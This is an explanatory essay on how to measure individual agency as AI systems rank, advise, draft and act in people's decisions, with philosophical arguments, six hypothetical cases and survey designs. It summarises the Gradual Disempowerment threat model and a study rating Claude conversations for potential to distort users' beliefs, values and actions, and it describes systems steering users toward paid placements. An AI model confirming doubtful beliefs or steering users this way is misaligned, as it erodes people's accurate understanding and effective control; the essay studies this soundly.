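# Measuring individual agency and effective choice as AI systems take on daily decisions

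## What person-level measures of agency are and why AI makes them matter

A person-level measure of agency is a number or rating that describes how far a person can pursue and achieve what they value. Social scientists have used such measures for decades, mostly in studies of poverty, health, work and politics. A survey may ask people to rate how much control they have over how their lives turn out. An interviewer may ask a married woman who in her household decides on large purchases. Researchers can average the results across a town or country, but each result describes one person, unlike an index of a country's institutions or an expert's estimate of a danger.

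These measures have a new use now that people let AI systems take part in decisions they used to make alone or with other people, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash, how to answer a landlord, or which job offer to take. People may be losing or gaining agency as they do this, and nobody can tell which without measuring it.

*Agency*, in a sense that draws heavily on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, is a person's ability to pursue and achieve what they value. A *choice* means picking one of at least two available courses of action. It is an *effective choice* if it exists, the person uses it and it brings about the result they chose. A tenant who has the legal right to challenge a rent increase but has never heard of the tribunal has only a formal choice. The choice becomes effective if the tenant goes to the tribunal and gets the rent lowered. *Delegation* means handing a decision,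 or a stage of one, to another person or to an AI system. People delegated decisions long before computers existed, and doing so need not reduce anyone's agency. Someone who pays an accountant to file a tax return usually gets the result they wanted with less trouble.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use "AI delegation" more narrowly, for cases where a person builds an AI system's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than before. By their definition, asking a chatbot what a fixed-rate mortgage is does not count, but taking out the mortgage it recommends without looking at another does. Delegation in the wider sense is easier to count because an observer can see that a stage of the decision has moved to the AI system. Applying the narrower sense requires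 knowing how much the person checked and thought, which a record of the conversation seldom shows.

### Four ways AI enters a decision

Suppose someone's car insurance is about to run out, and a comparison website *ranks* sixty quotes for them. The person still picks, but mostly from the top of the page, and may never see the fortieth quote. Ranking is the least conspicuous way AI takes part in decisions. It orders search results, news feeds and shop listings, and many people who rely on it every day would not say they use AI.

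The same person might ask a chatbot which policy to buy. The chatbot then *advises* by naming an option and usually giving reasons, and the person can follow, question or ignore the advice. If the old insurer refuses a claim, the chatbot can *draft* the letter of complaint. The person reads it, perhaps changes a line, and sends it under their own name, though the chatbot supplied the arguments and the tone. Finally, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in other software by itself) can *act* on the person's behalf by cancelling the old policy and buying a new one. The person may learn the details afterwards, or not at all.

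Agency does not necessarily decrease from each of these to the next. An agent told to find the "cheapest policy that covers my son as a driver" may deliver exactly what its user wanted, whereas a ranking that favours insurers who pay for placement can steer a person who believes the choice was entirely their own. A person's final approval is also weak evidence of agency. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that supervision can shrink to quick approval, with the machine supplying the framing, the alternatives and the default answer. In their account, meaningful supervision depends on whether the person has the time, information, incentive and engagement to contest what the system proposes.

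### How many people use AI, and for what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. Over half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably still below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so a worldwide average would hide large differences between countries.

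Much of this use involves ordinary personal decisions. The studies that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review found that people ask generative AI systems about health, law and money, and turn to them for emotional support. Younger people seem more willing than older ones to turn to AI for guidance on important matters. However, most of these studies recorded what people intended, were willing to do, or said they had done. Few observed anyone relying on AI in a decision with consequences, so the evidence that people ask AI these questions is much better than the evidence on what they do with the answers.

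We cannot infer how much people rely on AI systems from how many people use them. Research on older kinds of automation, summarised in the same review, found that people relied on machines too much in some settings and too little in others, and sometimes abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In other experiments, people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

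### The worry, and the reply to it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the broadest account of what might go wrong. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and some degree of consent. This dependence gives ordinary people leverage, because they can withhold their labour, money or votes, and it helps keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests even where nobody designed them to be.

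If AI systems become a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgement, firms, ministries and individuals would have sensible reasons to hand tasks over to them, and competition would penalise those who held back. As institutions came to need people less, people would have less leverage over them. People may keep all their formal rights but find that using them changes less. Losses of influence in one area can also lead to losses in another, for example when companies that no longer depend on a large workforce use their wealth to gain political influence. Kulveit and co-authors fear that many reasonable acts of delegation could add up to an irreversible loss of human influence, even without a coup or a malfunctioning AI system.

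This argument is about whole societies and does not translate neatly into a score for one person. Someone might get better medical advice, write better letters and reach more of their own goals in a year when citizens were collectively losing control over government. A measure of private decisions alone could stay level or rise even then.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that when people delegate to a doctor or a lawyer, they usually hand over only part of the decision, they can dispute the advice, and the professional is accountable for it. An AI system may instead supply a finished answer whose reasoning the user cannot inspect and for which no professional is liable. They add that there is almost no research on how repeated delegation affects the capacity to deliberate. They also warn that if many people consult the same few systems, their decisions may grow alike in ways that do not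 reflect their differences, a pattern that would not be visible in any single decision.

The reply is that delegation usually widens what people can do. A person who cannot afford a lawyer can now send a competent letter to a landlord. Someone who writes poorly in a country's official language can deal with its tax office. Handing over tedious decisions leaves time for the ones a person cares about, which is why people with money have long employed others to make decisions for them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept much of this. They write that AI advice can improve poor decisions, help where professionals are unavailable or too expensive, and suggest alternatives a person would not have thought of. They ask what AI advice is better or worse than, for whom, and under what institutional conditions.

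To measure what people give up by using AI, a researcher needs information about the alternatives each person had. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain when he could easily have seen a doctor may have given up something valuable, while someone who asks because the nearest doctor is a day's journey away has given up nothing. The two look the same in any count of AI use.

### How experts have rated the loss of agency

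Expert opinion is one substitute for such information. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI over 2025 to 2030, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines that risk as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control. Either may leave people disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled". The definition combines delegation with its possible effects, but people can delegate a great deal without becoming less capable, and they can lose control over their days without delegating anything, as when an employer's software begins to set their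 shifts. The definition of overreliance, a separate risk on the list, also includes weakened autonomy, so the experts' concern about autonomy is spread over two ratings.

To rate the severity of each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. MIT FutureTech defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, and harm to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. If a risk might cause several kinds of harm, experts were supposed to base their rating on the most severe.

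Agency is not among the ten, so experts had no obvious place to record an outcome in which millions of people lose the habit of deciding for themselves but there are no deaths, great financial losses or rights violations.

Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. The researchers also asked experts to rate the risks on the assumption that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. In that scenario, MIT reports, the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its chance was between 5 and 10 per cent. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, has cautioned against reading such numbers as forecasts. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," he told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks,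 according to 272 experts*. The number is also an expert estimate of how likely lost agency is to lead to disaster on some other scale, such as deaths or dollars, and does not measure how much agency anyone has lost.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) also treats autonomy as a subject in its own right. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places "risks to human autonomy" in the systemic group, next to effects on the labour market. This grouping fits the worry about delegation, since people could lose autonomy through systems that work as intended and that nobody is misusing. Such a loss is also harder to detect, because there may be no incident to report. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive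 data, they may leave people exposed. Better measurement would give them that data sooner.

### The vocabulary of measurement

An *indicator* is something researchers can observe that stands in for something they cannot. Nobody can observe agency directly, so every measure of it relies on indicators, such as answers to a survey question or the number of times a person overrules an AI recommendation.

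*Validity* is the degree to which an indicator tracks what the researcher wants to know. For example, the number of times a person opens a chatbot is a poor indicator of how many decisions they have handed over to it, because much of that use may be spell-checking.

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measure's results. A kitchen scale that gives 500 grams, then 540, then 470 for the same bag of flour is unreliable. A scale that always gives 550 grams for a 500-gram bag is reliable but wrong, so reliability does not guarantee validity. Two researchers sorting the same conversations into "asked for information" and "handed over the decision" need to agree most of the time, or the count will depend on who did the sorting.

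A measure is *sensitive* if it changes when the thing it is meant to measure changes. A spelling test with words like "cat" and "dog" gives nearly every ten-year-old full marks. If the children's spelling got worse over the next year, they would still get full marks, and the test would look reliable only because it is too easy to show the decline. A survey question on personal freedom has the same defect if almost everybody picks the top of the scale and keeps picking it while making fewer decisions for themselves.

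A *self-report* is what people tell a researcher about themselves, and a *behavioural measure* records what they do. A man may report spending two hours on his phone yesterday when the phone's log shows four. The log is more accurate about time, but it can't show whether he wanted to spend it that way, which matters as much for measuring agency. Records of AI use, such as the 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that one study examined, are also a better guide to what people did than self-reports, but they can't show whether people wanted to act that way.

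A *panel survey* questions the same people repeatedly, while an ordinary repeated survey draws a new sample each time. Suppose 20 of a village's 100 adults cycled to work last year and 20 cycle this year. An ordinary survey would show no change, but a panel might show that ten people gave up cycling and ten others took it up. Similarly, if AI widens some people's options and weakens other people's abilities, the average could hide both changes, and only a panel would reveal them.

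A panel also has to start before most of its members use AI every day, or researchers will have no data from before they did to compare with. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno raise the broader problem that people's habits and values shift with the tools they use, so there may no longer be an AI-free population to use as a baseline.

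## Deciding what counts as a loss of agency

Anyone measuring a loss of agency must first decide which changes in a person's life to count. Suppose a man used to buy his own train tickets and now has an AI agent buy them. If agency means making the choice himself, he has lost some. If it means travelling when and how he wants, he has probably lost nothing, and he has gained some if the AI finds trains he would have missed. Surveys based on these two definitions will give different results.

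Sen's account of agency separates them. It is among the sources researchers cite most often when designing measures of agency, as Alkire (2008) notes in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, a review of measures used in poverty research.

### Agency and well-being

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), Sen views people from two perspectives and holds that neither can be reduced to the other. *Well-being* is how well a person's own life goes. *Agency* includes everything the person has reason to pursue, even goals that don't benefit them or that leave them worse off. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he combines this distinction with one between achieving something and being free to achieve it. *Well-being freedom* is the freedom to advance one's own well-being, and *agency freedom* is the freedom to advance whatever goals and values one has reason to advance.

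Sen uses Gandhi to show that a person's agency freedom can grow while their well-being falls. When the authorities in British India released Gandhi from confinement at home and let him return to politics, he gained agency freedom, but he used it to fast and accept other hardships that reduced his well-being. Alkire gives a smaller-scale example of a volunteer at a homeless shelter who does what she values until late in the evening and ends up tired and anxious.

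An AI system can also improve a person's well-being while reducing their agency. For example, a budgeting assistant might keep a woman from sending money to her brother. She might end the year richer and better rested, but less able to do what she cares about. A survey of income, health and stress would record an improvement.

Sen does not think agency should always come first. He writes that a state may have better grounds for helping a man overcome hunger than for helping him build a monument to his hero, even if the man would rather have the monument. But a measure of lost agency has to account for the monument, because people can be well fed and still have no power to pursue their own goals.

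### Direct control and effective power

A person has *direct control* when they make the choice and carry out the procedure themselves. They have *effective power* when they get what they would have chosen because they would have chosen it, no matter who acts on it. On Alkire's reading of the 1984 lectures, someone who makes every decision about a business has control of it throughout, even if the business fails.

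*The Idea of Justice* illustrates effective power with an unconscious accident victim. He decides nothing, but if the doctor picks the treatment she knows he would have wanted, his freedom is intact. Suppose he is known to reject medicines developed through cruel experiments on animals, and the doctor believes such a medicine would help him most. She upholds his effective power if she withholds it out of respect for his view, but serves his well-being instead if she gives it to him for his own good. An AI system that picks what is best for its user by somebody else's standard is like the doctor who gives the medicine.

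The words "because they would have chosen it" exclude cases where people get what they want by luck. Sen describes a believer whose religious practice happens to match what the state enforces. The believer gets what he wants, and Sen thinks that is worth something, since a heretic in the same country has a much worse life. But the believer's wishes don't influence what the state does. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, turns this point into a test, by which a person choosing between A and B is free only if preferring A would get them A and preferring B would get them B.

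This makes satisfaction a poor guide to effective power. A researcher needs to know what would have happened if the person had wanted something else. That is usually hard to find out when a doctor or a government makes the decision. It is easier with software, because the researcher can change the stated preference, run the system again and see whether the recommendation changes.

### The argument from the faithful assistant

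Effective power supports a simple argument that delegating to a good AI system costs nothing:

1. A person has agency over a decision to the extent that they have effective power over it.
2. Effective power does not depend on who makes the choice or carries it out.
3. A faithful assistant does what its user would have chosen, and would do something else if the user wanted something else.
4. So a user who hands a decision to a faithful assistant keeps effective power over it.
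5. So the user loses no agency.

The second premise is Sen's own view. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which good things count only if people obtain them by their own active choice. Sen replied that he never intended this, and Pettit defends him with Sen's example of the police. Officers who prevent street crime serve the freedom of people who do not want to be mugged, even though the officers have all the control. Denying the premise and counting only direct control would have the odd result that a town became less free whenever it hired someone competent to do a job.

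The third premise is harder for an assistant to satisfy than it may seem. Pettit lists several arrangements that would satisfy it. The helper may follow what the person says now or said earlier, or may guess what the person wants, knowing that bad guesses will lead to dismissal. The person may also have what Pettit calls *virtual* control, which means they leave an arrangement alone only because it gives them what they want, and would step in if it stopped doing so. Virtual control lets people delegate without constant supervision. But it works only if the user would notice when things went wrong, and someone who cannot tell a good tax return from a bad one might not. An assistant that suggests the same popular holiday to everybody also fails the premise, even if most of its users enjoy it.

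Even if an assistant is faithful, Pettit's republican theory of freedom gives a reason to reject the first premise. In this tradition, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if the interference never happens. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to give his poor subjects plentiful food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best foreign hospitals. They may take or refuse any of it, but their preferences are decisive only as long as the ruler remains willing.

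Pettit argues by analogy that people are not free if they get what they want only as long as someone else allows it. If getting what one wants were enough for freedom, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Almost everyone rejects that, which is why freedom requires that a person could also have had the other option. But if it were enough to have both options with someone else's permission, a servant could become free by learning to flatter her master, and Pettit thinks we should reject that for the same reason. The user of a faithful assistant may be in the servant's position. The company that runs the assistant could raise its price, withdraw it or alter it to favour the company's partners, so the user gets what she would have chosen only as long as the company allows.

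Sen's reply in *The Idea of Justice* compares three situations of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. In the first, nobody helps her. In the second, a social security system or volunteers always provide help, so she goes out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen grants that she has a kind of freedom with the servants that she lacks with the volunteers. But a republican has to call her unfree both with volunteers and with no help, and so has to say that providing helpers made no difference to her freedom. Sen concludes that being able to do something and not depending on others for it are separate parts of freedom, and that a theory can include both.

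In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash suggests that Sen's approach can account for the dependence too. If relying on volunteers injures the woman's self-respect, she lacks something that people have reason to value. This works less well for AI because few people probably feel humiliated by relying on software. A measure of self-respect would therefore miss most of the dependence that worries Pettit.

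Pettit's point that this kind of dependence comes in degrees is more useful for measurement. A person whose records and habits are all tied to one supplier is far more at its mercy than someone who could switch to a rival assistant in ten minutes. The comparison with life before AI also matters, since someone who now relies on a company may previously have relied on a bad-tempered relative. The republican objection therefore refutes the claim that delegation causes no loss of agency, at least for users who cannot easily leave, but it does not show that they get less of what they want today. A researcher should record dependence separately, because subtracting it from a single score would make a well-served but dependent user look the same as a badly served one.

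Another objection is that control matters in itself. On Alkire's reading, Sen partly accepts this, since his concept of agency includes both effective power and control. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, considers a shopper who loses every option except the one she was going to buy anyway. He argues that her freedom has shrunk, whatever one thinks about her interests, though standard economic theory treats her as no worse off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives a starker case, in which a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

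These examples show that unused options matter, and a faithful assistant can leave them all open. The better case for control comes from things people want to do themselves. A man may want to write to a friend's widow himself. If an assistant produces exactly the letter he would have written, he still has not got what he wanted. *The Idea of Justice* allows for this by counting the process behind an outcome as part of it. A defender of the argument can then say that the assistant was not faithful, because the man would have chosen to write the letter himself.

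With that answer, the argument still holds but is harder to apply, because nobody can tell whether a person lost anything by delegating a decision without knowing whether that person cared about making it. The answer also leaves open whether people lose agency when a skill fades from disuse, a question that requires evidence about what they can do without AI.

### What existing measures leave out

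Alkire compared existing measures with Sen's concept and found that most of them covered control but neglected effective power. Surveys commonly ask who in the household makes a given decision. If a woman answers that her husband does, he may be dominating her, or she may be glad to be rid of the chore, so some researchers also ask whether she could make the decision if she wished. Alkire explains that effective power is harder to measure because the researcher has to analyse the situation and predict how other people would act.

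Alkire found a promising lead in the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of *proxy agency*, in which people get others with expertise or influence to act for them, sometimes to avoid the work of learning the skill. His description, written in 2000, fits much of today's delegation to AI well. But his questionnaires measure how confident people are of getting a result, and confident people can be wrong, so Alkire also asks for objective indicators of effective power.

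The measures she reviewed also dealt almost entirely with goals that benefit the person, their family or their community. They did not cover goals such as saving a rainforest or looking after orphans. An AI system that made people with such goals more prosperous but less able to help others would score well on all of these measures.

Many researchers measure agency by counting assets such as land, schooling or a radio instead of asking people directly. Alkire objects that the same assets give different people different amounts of agency. She describes two people with equal land and tools, one of whom loves farming while the other longs to play the guitar in the city but stays for his ageing parents. Access to an AI system, like land or tools, can give different people different amounts of agency.

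Alkire's most important distinction for survey design comes from Sen's phrase about what people "value and have reason to value". She defines *ability* as whether people can act on behalf of things that researchers assume they have reason to value, and *autonomy* as whether they can act on behalf of what they themselves value. Suppose an AI agent makes it possible for a widow to sell her house in an afternoon. She has gained an ability, but if her sons are pressing her to sell and she wants to stay, she lacks autonomy. Alkire's meaning is close to that of psychologists, who use "autonomy" for acting for reasons one endorses rather than under pressure, and she suggests their questionnaires as a way to measure it.

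To measure ability, a researcher has to list the things worth being able to do, and may impose their own tastes. Measuring autonomy avoids this by relying on what people want now, but people adapt their wants to their circumstances. Qizilbash discusses Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who tells her husband that he arranged everything to his own taste, and that she came to share it or pretended to. People who see only what a ranking algorithm shows them might similarly come to want it, and would then truthfully report that they get what they want. Because wants can adapt in this way, Sen adds that a person needs an adequate opportunity to reason about what she really wants.

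Alkire also reports a scheme that Alsop and co-authors developed for the World Bank in 2006, which tests separately for the three parts of an effective choice: existence, use and achievement. The scheme is practical because each test calls for different evidence about what options the person had, what they did, and what happened afterwards. The test of use is its weak point, because Alsop and co-authors define agency as the ability to make purposeful choices, and a person who gets the right result through someone else's decision appears not to have exercised that ability. When people delegate to AI, it makes sense to count a choice as used if the person knowingly handed it over and told the assistant what they wanted.

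Alkire warns against using a single score for a person's agency across their whole life. A woman may have full say as a wife and mother while custom shuts her out of paid work. A measure should therefore apply to a particular kind of decision.

### Six test cases

The six imaginary people below each face one kind of decision. We describe their circumstances in enough detail to know what each has gained or lost, so we can judge any proposed measure by whether it detects those gains and losses.

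Ines, a nurse, used to do her family's food shopping every Saturday, but has willingly handed it over to an AI agent. She has told it what her family eats, what she can spend, and to buy the vegetables from the village shop, which is more expensive, because she wants the shop to survive. She looks over the deliveries, and when her mother visits she takes over the shopping again with one tap. Ines has given up direct control but kept her effective power, including over a goal unrelated to her own well-being. A strict measure of control would record a loss. Alkire's summary of Sen defines control as being *able* to make the choice, and by that definition she still has it. Pettit would have little to object to, since she can stop using the agent whenever she likes.

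**Martin, the approver.** Martin is 58 and used to choose how to invest his pension after an evening reading brochures. Now his pension company's AI system sends him a proposal every few months, and he approves it unread. He has never told it what he wants, and it proposes the same plan to everyone his age. The plan suits him for now. Martin has kept the last step of direct control but lost his effective power, because he would have received the same proposal if he had wanted something different. He also lacks virtual control, because he would not notice if the plan stopped suiting him. Surveys of who decides and of satisfaction would both miss this loss, because Martin would answer that he decides and that he is content.

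**Yusuf, the steered chooser.** Yusuf is looking for work. The jobs website he uses used to list every local vacancy by date, and he read them all. Now an algorithm picks twenty for him and puts employers who pay for placement at the top. He compares the twenty carefully and applies for a warehouse job. He never sees an electrician's apprenticeship that he would have preferred. He still has direct control over the final pick, but he no longer controls what he picks from, and his effective power has fallen. If the warehouse job had been his favourite all along, a measure of results would show no loss, but by Sen's argument about the shopper, his freedom would still have shrunk.

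Rosa, who is 71, has to book her doctor's appointments through an AI system. She used to book at the reception desk or by telephone, but the surgery has closed both, and no other surgery nearby is taking patients. The system works well and gives her the appointments she asks for. She still chooses her appointments but has lost control over how she books them. Her effective power is the same as before, for as long as the service lasts. The accounts disagree most sharply about her case. Sen's test of what a person can actually do shows no loss, while Pettit would say that she now gets her appointments only as long as whoever runs the system allows it.

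**Helen, whose decision has no effect.** Helen works in a supermarket. Every month she fills in a form with the shifts she would like, and her manager used to follow it when he could. Scheduling software now sets the shifts from sales forecasts and ignores the forms, but nobody has told the staff. Helen uses no AI and decides alone what to write, so she would get a perfect score on a measure of control alone, even though she has lost her effective power over her hours. Some months she happens to get the shifts she asked for, and she may believe that the form still works.

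**Tomas** is blind. A neighbour used to read him his post on Sundays but never had time to go through a disputed bill, so Tomas paid bills he thought were wrong. An AI system on his phone now reads him every letter and helps him write back, and last month he got a heating bill reduced. He has gained direct control and effective power. Sen would compare him with the disabled woman who can now leave her house. Pettit would point out that he now depends on a company, though before that he depended on a neighbour's free time and could do less.

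The table applies the World Bank scheme to the same people, next to the changes in control and effective power.

| Person | Direct control | Effective power | Does the choice exist? | Does the person use it? | Does it achieve the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Down, but she can resume it at once | Same | Yes | Yes, through the agent | Yes |
| Martin | Down to a final tap | Down | Yes, he could refuse | In form only | The result suits him by luck |
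| Yusuf | Same over the pick, down over the list | Down | Yes, among fewer jobs | Yes | In part |
| Rosa | Same over the appointment, down over how she books | Same while the service lasts | Yes for appointments, no for avoiding the system | Yes | Yes |
| Helen | Same over the form | Down | On paper only | Yes | No, except by luck |
| Tomas | Up | Up | Yes, and it is new | Yes | Yes |

Figures on AI adoption are the easiest to collect, but they don't show which of these people have lost agency. A survey of AI use would count Ines, Martin, Rosa and Tomas as users, and probably Yusuf if he were told that a ranked list of jobs counts. One of these users has gained a great deal, while another has handed his pension to a system that has no information about his wishes. The survey would count Helen as a non-user, although she has lost all influence over her working hours because of software.

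## Counting the decisions a person makes

One way to look for lost agency is to count the decisions in someone's life and calculate what share the person still makes. This share measures direct control, not effective power, but it can show which parts of life control has moved in. Calculating it requires the total number of decisions, and the popular figures for that total are not usable.

### What counts as one decision

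Adults are often said to make 35,000 decisions a day, which would be one every 1.6 seconds over sixteen waking hours. A total that high would have to include glances and footsteps, which nobody could report on or hand to an AI system.

The claim that people make more than 200 decisions a day about food comes from a 2007 study by Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* describes their method. They asked 154 people how many decisions about eating and drinking they made in a day, and the average answer was 14.4. Then they asked how many decisions went into a typical meal, including when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat. They multiplied these answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person had in a day, which gave an average of 226.7. Wansink and Sobal took the difference, 212.3, to be the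 number of decisions people make without noticing.

Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, reject this. They attribute the difference to the *subadditivity effect*, people's tendency to give higher estimates when asked about the parts of something separately than when asked about the whole. Someone who guesses three decisions under each of the five headings, and eats or drinks fifteen times a day, arrives at 225 without anyone having observed a decision. Wansink later lost his academic post and had 18 articles retracted, but this study was not among them, and the criticism concerns its method. The figure also appears in scholarly work, including *Food Decision-Making*, a review of how weight and age affect eating, which opens by stating it as fact.

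The same day can contain 14 food decisions or 227, depending on how finely a researcher divides it. If a man lets an AI system plan his dinner, he gives up one decision on the coarse count and perhaps fifteen on the fine one. Claassen and co-authors found that theories of decision-making offer limited guidance on what counts as a single decision. They recommend defining decisions by concrete situations, such as choosing between salad and pasta, and focusing on those relevant to the person's own goals.

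A workable rule is to count one decision whenever something is settled that could have gone another way and the person could name the result that evening. "We had pasta" counts as one decision, including any smaller choices about timing and portions. The rule must stay the same in every wave of a survey, or the totals will change with it.

The denominator has to include decisions that other people and machines make for a person, so the rule refers to what is settled, regardless of who settles it. Ines, the nurse whose AI agent does the family shopping, might once have picked forty items a week herself. If a researcher asks only about decisions she remembers making, those forty disappear from both the numerator and the denominator, and she seems to make all her own decisions.

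*Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* models a daily choice of meal as two steps, coming up with options and then evaluating them. Most theories of decision-making leave out the first step because they grew out of laboratory experiments in which the experimenter supplies the options. AI systems often take over that step. A person who picks one of three dinners suggested by an app still counts as having decided, so a researcher also needs to record where the options came from.

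### Lists, diaries and prompts

Nobody can record every decision, so researchers have to sample them. The cheapest method is to take a fixed list of life domains and ask a few questions about who usually decides in each. Seven domains can come from time-use surveys, in which people account for how they spent a day: food and shopping, paid work, education, care of children and relatives, travel, leisure, and time with friends and family. But these surveys give little space to matters that take little time, and some of those have large consequences, such as a pension, on which a person may spend ten minutes a year. The list therefore needs three more domains, for a total of ten: health; savings and insurance; and housing, bills and official letters.

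The list takes only a few minutes to go through, and it covers decisions that come up once or twice a year. However, people have to generalise about what "usually" happens, and the list doesn't show how many decisions a domain contains. Someone who chooses every meal but lets an app choose the groceries has no good answer if the list has only one question about food.

An end-of-day diary records particular events instead of generalisations. Each evening the person writes down what was decided that day and by whom. This takes perhaps 15 minutes a day, and busy people are likely to drop out. The diary also misses rare decisions. Martin, who approves his pension company's proposals unread, might receive four a year, so a one-week diary would have about an 8 per cent chance of including one.

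Prompting people at random moments relies less on memory. Suppose a person's phone buzzes six times a day with a question about what they decided, or what was decided for them, in the last half-hour. Their answers will include small things they would forget by evening, such as accepting a suggested reply to a message. But six half-hours cover less than a fifth of a waking day, and the chance of catching Martin's proposal in a week falls below 2 per cent. The prompts also interrupt people 42 times a week, and people will ignore many of them when they are driving or arguing, which may be when they are making decisions that matter.

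Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development recommend combining methods, including diaries and digital tracking. A sensible combination for measuring agency is the fixed list, covering the past three months, for important decisions and a one-week diary for everyday ones. Prompts are most useful with a small subsample, to find out how much the diaries leave out.

### Turning the sample into numbers

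Suppose a survey has recorded *n* decisions for one person. For each decision *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the person made it and 0 if anyone or anything else did, and let *w*ᵢ be a weight for how much is at stake. Whether *s*ᵢ is 1 or 0 can depend heavily on how the survey asks who decided. Three numbers then summarise the person's position:

Plain share = Σ*s*ᵢ / *n*

Domain count = the number of domains in which at least one *s*ᵢ is 1

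Weighted share = Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

In a hypothetical example, researchers interview Leila, a school caretaker, in two successive years and record fifty decisions each time. Between the interviews, she lets AI systems take over twenty small choices, mostly about meals, routes and what to watch. She also starts making two decisions about her insurance and bank that her sister used to make, with a chatbot explaining the letters.

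| Decisions | Number | Weight of each | Self-made, first year | Self-made, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (a meal, a route, a film) | 40 | 1 | 36 | 16 |
| Medium (a bill, an insurance policy, a repair) | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Large (new working hours, a course of treatment) | 2 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| **Plain share** | | | 44/50 = 88% | 26/50 = 52% |
| **Weighted share** | | | 216/240 = 90% | 216/240 = 90% |

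Her domain count stays at nine out of ten because she has started deciding about savings and insurance but no longer decides anything about travel.

The fall in the plain share reflects a real change: Leila decides far fewer things than she did. The weighted share is level because the two medium decisions she gained exactly offset the twenty small ones she lost, so it would be a mistake to report that nothing changed. A researcher should look at which decisions she gained and lost, and ask whether she wanted to hand over the small choices and could take them back. If so, the fall in the plain share probably reflects a convenience. It is more worrying if the apps came with her phone and she has never found the setting to turn them off.

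The result also depends on the weights. If medium decisions had a weight of 5, her weighted share would fall from 93 to 88 per cent. The two large decisions carry half the total weight, so misclassifying one of them would move the result by 25 percentage points. It is therefore better to publish the weighted share with a list of the heaviest decisions.

People should weight their own decisions by how much is at stake, in keeping with the advice to concentrate on decisions that bear on their own goals. The weights should stay fixed after the first survey wave. If people rate the stakes again each year, they may conclude that the decisions they no longer make never mattered much, and the weighted share of decisions they make themselves would then rise as they gave decisions up.

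### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Besides surveying people, researchers can analyse the records AI companies keep of what users typed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This differs from a loss of agency, because a prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts on his own values within them would count as empowered, however few options he has. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately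 or to act on their values. Their example of a loss that does not count is forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the study measured disempowerment *potential*, the features of a conversation that make disempowerment possible. Reality distortion potential arises when Claude confirms a doubtful belief, for example. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user asks Claude to rule on right and wrong, and action distortion potential when a user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. Each has four levels. For action distortion, the mild level includes a user who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps the final say. At the moderate level, a user regularly delegates some significant decisions, and at the severe level, a user outsources many decisions across different parts of life.

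A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated those for each kind of potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for the three kinds of potential:

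| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

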